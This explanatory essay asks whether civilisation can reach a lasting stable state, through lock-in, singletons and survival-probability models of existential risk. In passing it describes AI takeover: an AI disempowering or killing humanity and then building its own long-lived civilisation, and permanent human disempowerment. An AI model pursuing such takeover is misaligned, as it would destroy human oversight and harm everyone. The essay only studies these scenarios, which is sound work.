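# Can a civilisation reach a lasting stable state?

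## What a lasting state of civilisation would be

A lasting state of civilisation is a condition that human society, or whatever succeeds it, could enter and then very probably remain in for millions of years or longer. Writers on humanity's long-term future disagree about whether such a state is achievable. Some expect that advanced artificial intelligence, or institutions that rely on it, could end recurring catastrophe and preserve a chosen order almost indefinitely. Others expect every order to decay, or to fall to something its founders did not foresee.

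*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that institutions could last far longer than Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, or the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote the report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future. Its historical examples seem to support doubts that a civilisation could reach a lasting stable state. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill replies that past change does not imply future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in one slot.

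A roulette ball stops because friction drains its energy, so the comparison shows little about history unless we can say what plays the part of friction there. MacAskill answers that people have lacked control over the future because they die, cannot fix the values of the next generation and cannot build institutions that reliably represent them after their death. He thinks technology could remove these limits and also reduce the shocks that upset rulers' plans. Most of the dispute is about whether technology could do this.

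### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) says that even a pandemic that killed 95 per cent or more of the world's population would not be existential if the survivors could recover. An existential catastrophe could also leave everybody alive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list permanent human disempowerment alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and note that disempowerment could coincide with material prosperity. Some existential catastrophes would therefore be very stable states.

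In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The risk need not be zero, although even a small constant risk adds up over enough time. The relevant measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance that something ends in a given period if it has lasted until then.

Several of the arguments depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They also depend on alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. Even an aligned system might undergo value drift, an unintended change in its goals over time, as people and institutions do. Technological maturity is the point at which essentially every important technology has been invented, after which no new invention could upset the existing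 order.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom, who coined the term, writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

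Nobody can observe anything for a million years, so "stable" needs a careful definition. Forethought's 2023 report calls a feature of the world very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is the probability that would be assigned by an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but who still cannot predict the weather or the exact DNA of future people. We can then say that an institution is "50% likely to be very stable", meaning that we are unsure what that observer would conclude.

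### Survival, institutions and values

Arguments about a stable civilisation concern whether civilisation survives, a particular institution endures, or a set of values persists. Each of these can continue without the others.

Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, by one of Bostrom's figures, while its governments and creeds came and went. Values can also outlive the institutions around them. The Bible's writers still influence the world, long after the states they lived under disappeared, because they wrote their views down. Forethought's 2023 report points out that this preserves their values only partly, since nobody can now determine what they would have thought about a moral dilemma that a new technology creates.

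An institution can also last while values change. The same report describes an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The procedure would persist, and the voters could keep changing their minds. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy is the final form of human government. Bostrom says Fukuyama could be right even if technology transformed the beings who live under it.

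The most uncomfortable combination is lasting values without human survival. MacAskill writes in the 2025 Forethought essay that if AI disempowers or kills humanity, it will probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. The AI's goals might then last for a very long time with no humans left.

A stable feature can also be a pattern of change. A civilisation might grow for a thousand years, collapse, recover and collapse again, always moving between the same two levels of development. Each year would differ from the last and no government would survive a full cycle, but the range of the cycle could be as durable as any constitution.

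### Candidate long-run states

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. His argument is largely about which of these can last.

Extinction is by definition an absorbing state, one that is never left once entered, so the cumulative probability of having entered it can only rise with time. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals did not. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. He offers both figures as guesses, but they suggest that human extinction would not necessarily leave this region of space empty.

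Recurrent collapse would be hard to sustain because its cause would have to strike every advanced civilisation, resist every attempt to counter it, and still never kill off the species. Bostrom compares this to a carefully calibrated thermostat, and observes that all historical collapses have been local. He also argues that if each cycle carries some chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to a higher level, the pattern eventually breaks with probability one, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. With a 1 per cent chance per cycle, the probability of still cycling after 500 cycles is below 1 per cent.

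Bostrom also considers an older argument for cycles, which is that a closed system with finitely many possible states must either settle into one of them or return to earlier states. He does not think we can learn much about actual history from this, since the universe is only about 13.7 billion years old and humanity has had nowhere near enough time to go through its possible conditions.

In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above the present level. Bostrom finds a halt at today's level implausible because the world economy would be almost 50 times larger by 2100 if it kept growing at the rate of the half-century before he wrote. A later halt would also need a cause. Physical law does not appear to forbid further development, and technical difficulty would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Humanity might instead decide to stop, but that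 decision would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years, without surveillance or mind control so extensive that it would itself transform the human condition. Still, he thinks a plateau could last more easily than a cycle of recurrent collapse, because a very stable political system might preserve the status quo.

Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition, for instance through vastly longer lives or minds that run on computers. A posthuman civilisation could fall back to a human level, but he suggests that the yearly chance of this might decline once critical technologies exist and self-sustaining space colonies have spread. This matters because a chance that never declined would eventually end posthumanity, by the same reasoning that rules out an endless cycle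 of collapses.

Bostrom's categories mostly track survival and technology. They say little about what a civilisation would want, which is where Forethought's 2023 report begins. It opens with five claims:

- A: humanity will almost certainly go extinct within the next million years.
- B: Darwinian pressure will drive intelligent life to spread through space and evolve towards maximal reproductive fitness.
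- C: moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to one specific higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- D: nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the following 1,000 years.
- E: many features of society could be stabilised for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, so the long-run outcome depends on what happens early on.

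Claims A to C imply that the outcome is already settled, while D implies that it never will be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend E. They think D is unlikely, but allow that someone could reasonably argue that A, B or C describes the probable outcome. This is consistent with defending E, which is only the claim that many stable forms are possible. Civilisation could still tend strongly towards one of them.

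Claim D comes closest of the five to denying that lasting states exist, but it doesn't quite do so. A civilisation's survival could be stable, with very low existential risk, while its inhabitants kept arguing and changing course in ways nobody could forecast. Evidence for D would therefore count heavily against permanent values but rather little against existential security.

### The dispute over "lock-in"

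Lock-in is the usual term for the moment when some part of the long-run future becomes settled. Three definitions are in use, and they classify some real cases differently.

Ord, quoted in Forethought's 2023 report, says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This definition is hard to apply to a ruler, human or artificial, who has the power to change society but never will. The ruler can change society and the subjects can't, so whether it is locked in depends on whose options one counts. The question is harder still if the ruler is an AI system that somebody designed to dislike certain changes. MacAskill regards rulers who could change course but won't as some of the central examples a definition should cover.

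In the 2025 essay, MacAskill finds it awkward too to define a locked-in society as one whose present state will very probably persist. A strict reading of "persist" excludes boom-and-bust cycles, and a loose one includes states that nobody would call locked in. He also describes a case in which no state persists. Either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after somebody builds aligned superintelligence. The regime might then change dramatically over the centuries, but the eventual outcome would still depend on which country had become dominant.

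Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this by defining lock-in as an event. A feature is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction qualifies. So would many independent groups leaving for space in different directions, if this made global coordination permanently infeasible. The main weakness, which Forethought's 2023 report acknowledges, is that the definition does not distinguish a dictator who rashly fixes his current opinions from a society that remains open to changing its mind but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to do so. The definition also sets no sharp threshold for "notable" uncertainty.

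MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence". An effect counts if it could easily have failed to occur, if it should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes the expected value of the future. Suppose an early accident settles which of two cultures fills the galaxy, and the two look equally good to everyone now alive. The effect would be permanent, but it would fail the last condition. That condition is reasonable for MacAskill's purpose, which is to find out what people could usefully influence today. For the question of whether a stable state can exist, the event-based definition of 2023 seems better, because it doesn't depend on how good the outcome is.

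### How long is "lasting"?

Bostrom compresses the Earth's history into one year. On that scale, *Homo sapiens* evolved less than 12 minutes ago, agriculture began a little over a minute ago, and the Industrial Revolution took place within the last two seconds. A state that lasted a million years would fill almost two hours, far longer than any human institution has lasted.

The next limit is how long the Earth stays habitable. MacAskill estimates hundreds of millions of years, while Forethought's 2023 report gives a few billion, after which the Sun's expansion will rule out life here. Either is long enough for a state that lasts a million years, but a civilisation would probably have to leave the planet to maintain one for a billion. Life in space could plausibly continue for trillions of years (one trillion is more than seventy times the present age of the universe), until the last stars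 die or usable resources run out.

Arguments for stability weaken as the period grows. Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long in complete stagnation, giving up growth and new technology to avoid disturbance. To last billions of years, it would need space travel, and it might encounter aliens or some physical event that nobody has had time to study. Setting aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, or, more cautiously, that the probability is at least 20 per cent, though they did not calculate either estimate.

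### Feasible, likely and desirable

The claims in the 2023 report are mostly about feasibility. One is that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. This is not a prediction that the powers would agree.

Whether a lasting stable state is likely depends on further premises. The report gives one general argument that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society should end up in one eventually. This holds only if societies enter such states much more readily than they leave them, and the sceptics' concern is that societies would leave them. MacAskill goes further and expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human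 extinction or AI takeover.

A stable state would not necessarily be good. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He argues that this regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and says that it might then be "perpetually stable" and could be good, bad or neutral. A bad one would ruin the whole civilisation, since no flourishing neighbour would remain to invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. But refusing all stability is also risky, because without some lasting safeguard a society would have to avoid bad permanent rule anew in every century.

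## How long a civilisation lasts at a given level of risk

Suppose a civilisation that reaches the start of any century has a probability r of ending during that century. Its probability of surviving one century is then 1 − r. To last n centuries it must survive each one in turn, so the probabilities multiply to give (1 − r)^n. The same formula works for an institution or a set of values, provided its end is permanent.

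If the risk per century is a constant r, a civilisation's expected lifetime is the sum of its chances of reaching each century. Counting the present century, that is 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + ..., which equals 1/r. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, counts only the centuries that a civilisation completes and gets (1 − r)/r, so a risk of 1 per cent gives 99 centuries instead of 100. Most civilisations would fall short of this average, because a few very long-lived ones raise it. At 1 per cent per century, half would be gone after 69 centuries. Because the risk is constant, a civilisation that has already lasted a thousand centuries has the same expected future as one that has just begun.

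In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes two of Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century at 1 in 6, and the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000. If the 1-in-6 risk continued indefinitely, which Ord does not claim, civilisation would last six centuries on average. It would have a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and about one chance in 80 million of surviving a hundred.

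At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, the odds of survival stay better than even for about 690,000 years, and the expected lifetime is a million years. But the chance of lasting a million years is only 37 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the risk per century, r, must satisfy (1 − r)^10,000 = 0.9, which gives about 1 in 95,000. So if Ord is right about natural risk, civilisation would have to cut it nearly tenfold to meet this standard, even after removing every danger that people create for themselves.

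Surviving for longer requires a much lower level of risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years. Even that small chance requires a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (his paper gives 1.6), roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many writers estimate for this century.

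The exponent can be the number of dangerous technologies instead of the number of centuries. Sittler imagines a civilisation that must develop 500 such technologies to reach technological maturity, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of destroying it. Its chance of reaching maturity is 0.99^500, or about 0.66 per cent, however slowly it develops them.

Risk could also rise. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a number of actors could each use a technology capable of ending it. If a constant number of actors gives a median lifetime of 600 years, increasing that number by 1 per cent a year would cut the median to about 190 years.

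### How fast risk has to fall

A civilisation can have a good chance of surviving for a finite period at a constant level of risk if that risk is low enough. A 90 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years would require a risk of about 1 in 95 billion per century. To have any chance of surviving indefinitely, a civilisation needs its risk to fall fast enough that the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite number.

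The reason is that 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r), so the chance of surviving a series of risks is never greater than e raised to minus their sum. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some century add up to less than one half. A civilisation that survives that century has a better than even chance of lasting forever, because the chance of at least one disaster cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. A civilisation has some chance of surviving that long, because it faces only finitely many risks up to then and none is certain to destroy it.

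Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and halves every century after that. The risks add up to 40 per cent, and multiplying the survival chances (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 and so on) gives about a 65 per cent chance of surviving forever. In Ord's example in *The Precipice*, the risk starts lower and falls more slowly, from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent to 0.81 per cent and so on, and the chance of surviving forever is just over 90 per cent.

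Now suppose the risk is 20 per cent divided by the number of the century, so it is 20 per cent in the first century, 10 per cent in the second and 6.7 per cent in the third. This risk also falls towards zero, but the sum of the risks grows without limit. Each time the civilisation's age doubles, its chance of having survived that long falls by about 13 per cent of its previous value. After a million years the risk is only 1 in 50,000 per century, but the chance of surviving that long is 14 per cent. The chance of surviving a billion years is about 3 per cent, and it continues to fall towards zero over longer periods.

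These two civilisations would look almost the same for a long time. After three centuries, one has a 68 per cent chance of having survived and the other 67 per cent. A few centuries of falling risk would therefore be weak evidence that a civilisation had reached a permanently stable state.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, measures the remaining danger in "years at risk" for anything from a hard drive's data to a civilisation. If the logarithm of the yearly survival chance is multiplied each year by a constant b below 1, the whole infinite future is as dangerous as 1/(1 − b) years at the initial level of risk. With b = 0.6, surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years without improvement. But this works only if every risk declines. In Eubanks's example, a giant comet has a constant yearly chance of destroying everything at once. However small that chance is, the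 probability of survival tends to zero over time, even if the civilisation keeps adding independent copies of whatever it wants to preserve.

### A secure state that can leak

Risk might instead fall in a single step. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts to estimate how much danger new technology adds. It assumes the same probability each year of leaving the dangerous period.

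A civilisation could also lose its security and return to peril. A chain with three states (perilous, secure and destroyed) allows for this. In each century, a perilous civilisation becomes secure with probability s, is permanently destroyed with probability d, and otherwise stays in peril, while a secure civilisation returns to peril with probability q.

Suppose that each century a civilisation has probability s of becoming secure and probability d of being destroyed. Let h be the probability that it becomes secure before it is destroyed. It can become secure this century, or it can survive without becoming secure and face the same odds in the next, so h = s + (1 − s − d)h. Solving this gives h = s/(s + d). With d = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the chance is one in three.

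The chance of reaching security depends only on the ratio of s to d. If both were ten times smaller, that chance would still be one in three, but the outcome would take ten times as long to arrive. This makes forecasts of total danger hard to interpret. *The Returns to Science* gives the example of a forecaster who expects a pandemic every year under present conditions and none afterwards, with a 90 per cent yearly chance that present conditions end. That forecaster would expect little more than one pandemic in total, even though the yearly danger is extreme while it lasts.

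For the expected lifetime, write P for the number of centuries a perilous civilisation can expect and S for the number a secure one can expect. Each gets the present century plus whatever follows from its next state:

P = 1 + sS + (1 − s − d)P

S = 1 + qP + (1 − q)S

The equation for S simplifies to S = P + 1/q. Putting that into the equation for P gives P = (1 + s/q)/d.

With d = 0.1 and no secure state, the civilisation's expected lifetime is ten centuries. With a secure state and s = 0.05, it is 510 centuries at a leak rate of q = 0.001, and about 500,000 centuries, or 50 million years, at q = 0.000001.

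In both cases the civilisation spends an average of ten centuries in peril, and the rest of its lifetime comes from secure periods that last an average of 1/q centuries each. Reaching security sooner would help much less than making it last. If q stayed at 0.001 and s rose from 0.05 to 0.9, its maximum when d is 0.1, the expected lifetime would be about 9,000 centuries. Lowering the leak rate q, by contrast, can extend the expected lifetime without limit. Whether a civilisation that is still in real danger can expect to last thousands of years or millions therefore depends on the leak rate.

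The leak rate does not affect whether a particular civilisation becomes secure. Whichever leak rate applies in the example, two-thirds of civilisations end before they first reach security, and more than half have ended by the ninth century. A very stable state can be possible, and can account for most of the average lifespan, but still be unlikely.

Once a civilisation has reached security, each lapse carries a two-thirds chance that it will be destroyed before it recovers. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting another million years, it would need a leak rate of about 1 in 63,000 per century. Even this assumes that a secure civilisation can end only after a lapse. If natural disasters could destroy it directly, at Ord's rate of 1 in 10,000 per century, its secure periods would last at most a million years on average, however small the leak rate.

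### What survival reveals about risk

So far we have assumed that the level of risk is known. In practice nobody knows it, and this uncertainty can make the expected risk fall over time even if nothing in the world changes.

Suppose that half of all civilisations face a constant 20 per cent risk of ending each century, half face a 0.1 per cent risk, and their inhabitants cannot tell which kind they live in. They should expect a risk of about 10 per cent in the first century. After ten centuries, 89 per cent of the dangerous civilisations have ended and nearly all of the safe ones remain, so survivors probably live in a safe one and should expect a risk of about 2 per cent in the next century. After fifty centuries, the expected risk is close to 0.1 per cent, even though the actual risk to each civilisation has not changed.

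Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, calculates the chance of survival under a constant hazard rate that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K. The average chance of surviving to time t is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which soon becomes close to 1/(Kt). For something that has lasted t years, the expected hazard rate approaches 1/t, so it has about even odds of lasting another t. This is the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. The average chance of survival still tends to zero, because a hazard that falls like 1/t adds up without limit.

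Ord traces the idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who considered drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black balls, returning each ball after it is drawn. If every share is initially equally likely, then after n white draws the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). For a danger that has been constant throughout humanity's 2,000 centuries, this gives a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. For a danger that has existed for only one century, such as a recent technology, it gives 1 in 3, which mostly reflects the assumption that every level of risk was equally likely.

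The Lindy effect fades if the risk is certain to exceed some minimum, because the expected hazard eventually stops falling. Ord shows that the effect can persist even if the hazard rises as a power of time, provided its scale is uncertain, but that it disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. It would therefore disappear in the biotechnology model, where the number of dangerous actors grows by a constant percentage each year.

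Sittler applies similar reasoning to humanity. If only a few causes, such as wars between major powers and pandemics, account for most of the risk, another thousand centuries of survival would be strong evidence that people had brought them under control. If new technologies keep adding independent risks, past survival is weaker evidence of future safety. With a remaining risk of one in a million per century, the chance of lasting a billion years would be only about 1 in 22,000.

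A forecaster who predicts declining risk may therefore expect people to build better protection, or may simply be reporting what survivors would have learnt about the risk. Only better protection improves the odds of surviving from now on.

Uncertainty about the risk also makes the expected lifetime a poor guide to how long a civilisation will last. In Ord's example, the expected lifetime is infinite even though the actual lifetime is finite with probability one. A comment in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a similar case to the St Petersburg game, a gamble in which every payout is finite but the average payout is infinite. The average lifetime comes almost entirely from the small chance that the risk is extremely close to zero.

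### What it is worth to reduce risk now

Thorstad uses Ord's constant-risk model to ask how much good it would do to reduce existential risk this century. He gives every completed century the same value, v, and treats every existential catastrophe as human extinction. If the risk per century is r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent, that is only four times the value of a single century.

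If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but leaves later risks unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later ones, or v/r in total. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r, or fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century whether it starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Halving a higher risk removes more percentage points of risk, but the future at stake is shorter. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one extra century, which undermines the common argument that the length of the possible future makes any reduction in risk astronomically valuable.

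Longer-lasting reductions in risk help less than one might expect. *High risk, low reward* values cutting risk by a fraction f in every future century at f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the initial risk per century. A permanent cut from 20 to 10 per cent would raise the value of the future from four centuries to nine. Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, but high risk limits this gain too. If value grows with the square of elapsed time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20 per cent and almost 50,000v at 0.2 per cent.

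Astronomical stakes become possible at high present risk if a secure state lies ahead. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, supposes that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level. Cutting this century's risk by f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of the future once the peril is over. The part before the plus sign can never exceed v. Everything beyond that depends on reaching the safe period and on how long it lasts. The table shows the value of cutting a present risk of 20 per cent by a tenth, in multiples of v.

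| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad concludes that the value can hardly be astronomical if the peril lasts about 50 centuries or more, or if the later risk is as high as 1 per cent per century. His figures suggest a stricter limit on the length of the peril. Each extra century of 20 per cent risk reduces the chance of reaching safety by a fifth, so ten extra centuries cancel out almost all the benefit of a tenfold reduction in later risk. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk over time and to reductions that last for different lengths of time.

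The three-state chain gives a similar answer without fixing the length of the peril in advance. If the present century counts as part of the lifetime, a one-off cut of f in the chance of destruction is worth f(1 + s/q) centuries. If security never comes, s is zero and the formula reduces to Thorstad's result. With s = 0.05, a one-tenth cut is worth about five centuries if q is 0.001, and about 5,000 centuries if q is 0.000001.

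Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough or soon enough. But doubt isn't enough to support his conclusion, because even a modest probability of a secure state can account for most of the value of reducing risk. Suppose somebody gives a 10 per cent chance that risk will fall to 0.01 per cent per century after two perilous centuries, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20 per cent per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if they rule out the secure state. In a comment on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper, Wei Dai argues that a risk of 10 per cent per century would persist after technological maturity only if some threat had no affordable defence. He guesses that there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance of such a threat.

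## Whether catastrophic risk falls as technology advances

Technology could either raise existential risk or lower it to the very low level that long survival requires. Better biology, for example, makes epidemics easier both to start and to stop.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. People often learn what a technology can do only after they have invented it, and they cannot uninvent it.

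He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them.

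Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- It could make mass destruction cheap and easy for individuals. He imagines a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials.
- It could give powerful states both the means and the incentive to cause devastation, for instance if whoever struck first could safely disarm the other side.
- It could tempt very many people to do slight harm that adds up to disaster, as greenhouse gas emissions would if the climate were much more sensitive to them.
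- It could cause devastation by accident, because nobody foresaw the danger.

"Devastation" need not be an existential catastrophe, since the death of 15 per cent of the world's population would count. The hypothesis could therefore be true of a civilisation that survives. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

There is some historical evidence that catastrophic risk has risen with technology. *Stable and Unstable Risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that Julius Caesar, Genghis Khan and Queen Victoria could not have destroyed civilisation even with all the resources of their empires, whereas Kennedy or Khrushchev might have. And if every new technology carries the same small chance of being one that would destroy civilisation, a civilisation that keeps inventing will eventually find one. It can escape only if it runs out of things to invent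 or learns to survive such technologies.

### Shulman's seven reasons

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote Forethought's 2023 report, thinks existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. He gave seven reasons in a 2022 comment on *the discount rate is not zero*, and EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes them in full.

He expects wealth and technology to protect us from all natural disasters. This assumes that people will keep paying for protection against events that almost never happen, and that the protection will not create dangers of its own. It would also reduce total risk only slightly at first, because natural causes make up less than a thousandth of this century's risk by Ord's estimates.

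Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would make civilisation immune to biological threats if they were used everywhere. These defences would have to work against pathogens designed to evade them, and people would have to maintain them through long periods without an attack.

Advanced technology would also let neutral countries withstand a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. This would reduce the risk of extinction but not the risk of war. The argument depends on some countries staying neutral and nobody attacking them.

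Shulman thinks industry will come to resemble information goods, with cheap local production and short supply chains that survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild if enough machines, designs and skilled people remained. Cheap local production could also put weapons within reach of more people, which is the danger in Bostrom's example of a nuclear bomb that is easy to make.

Space colonies would protect civilisation from disruptions that stay local. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources, but only if somebody solves alignment in time and the aligned systems keep both their goals and their advantage.

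Shulman argues that technology will make stable policies possible. AI police could, for billions of years, enforce a treaty against wars with weapons of mass destruction. He thinks the world would probably move from one situation to another until it reached a stable one. This argument, like a similar one in Forethought's 2023 report, holds only if stable situations are far easier to enter than to leave.

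Most of the case for permanently low risk rests on two of these reasons, space settlement and AI. Total risk cannot fall below the largest remaining danger, so risk near zero requires a defence against every serious threat, including those nobody has thought of. Protection against asteroids, pathogens and nuclear winter covers only known dangers. Local production might help survivors recover from an unexpected black ball, but only space settlement and AI could plausibly contain one.

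Shulman had made a similar case nine years earlier. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) lists space settlement and better means of prevention, such as surveillance and lie detection, among his reasons. It also lists two reasons he left out in 2022: the historical decline in violence, and the prospect of fewer surprises as humanity nears the limit of possible technology.

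### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Even if technology can provide safety, a society has to choose to pay for it. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models that choice. His economy has one sector that makes consumer goods and another that makes safety goods, such as pollution controls and secure laboratories. Workers produce the goods, scientists invent better ways to produce them, and society decides how many of each to put in either sector. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

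k × C^ε / H^β

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and k is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β how strongly safety output lowers it. If C and H both double, risk changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β).

If a fixed share of people work on safety, C and H eventually grow at the same rate. Risk then falls towards zero if β is larger than ε, and grows without limit if ε is larger. Aschenbrenner could not find good data on which is larger. He suspects it is ε, because risk seems to have risen over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has apparently risen too.

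But the share of workers and scientists devoted to safety can change, and whether it changes enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but if γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Rich people then gain little from consuming more but would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so they move workers and scientists into safety. They do this even if they are impatient, as in Aschenbrenner's example, which discounts future wellbeing by 2 per cent a year.

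The table shows what happens to risk in the long run.

| Strength of ε and β | Fixed share for safety | Best share, γ of 1 or less | Best share, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| ε moderately above β | Grows without limit | Settles above zero | Falls to zero |
| ε far above β | Grows without limit | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

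Risk keeps rising if ε is more than (1 + R)β, where R measures how productive research is, even if nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person only holds steady. In the long run, output per person grows at R times the rate of population growth, n. Total safety output then grows at (1 + R)n, which lowers risk at a rate of β(1 + R)n, while total consumption grows at n, which raises risk at a rate of εn. Estimates of R run from about 0.5 to 2, so survival becomes impossible once ε is somewhere between 1.5 and 3 times β. Halting population growth would not help, because safety technology would also stop improving and risk would stay constant at a high level.

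Most estimates of γ are above 1, so Aschenbrenner concentrates on the case in which risk rises and then falls. He sets ε at 0.4, β at 0.3 and today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year. In his simulation, risk rises for a long time before it falls, and civilisation has a 19.3 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Doubling population growth for thirty years would raise risk for centuries but make it decline sooner, increasing the chance of survival to 20.8 per cent. A boom that leaves no lasting increase in wealth lowers the chance slightly.

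The curve is hard to test because an observer at any time in the next few centuries would probably see only rising risk, whether or not the model is right.

### Whether faster progress is safer

A later paper also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a simpler model in which risk depends only on the level of technology. The total danger is the risk at each level multiplied by the time spent at that level, added up over all levels. Moving through a dangerous range twice as fast therefore halves the danger from that range, though it may make the next decade riskier.

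In this model, stopping technological progress makes a catastrophe inevitable in the long run, because the yearly risk stays constant at a level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might well fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one would presumably end in war.

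The argument holds only if all technologies that affect risk, including safety technologies, speed up together. Suppose the risk at time t is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/t², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as t^0.5, the total risk over all time is finite and civilisation may survive. If technology speeds up to t^1.5 while the safety factor still shrinks as 1/t², the total is infinite and survival is impossible.

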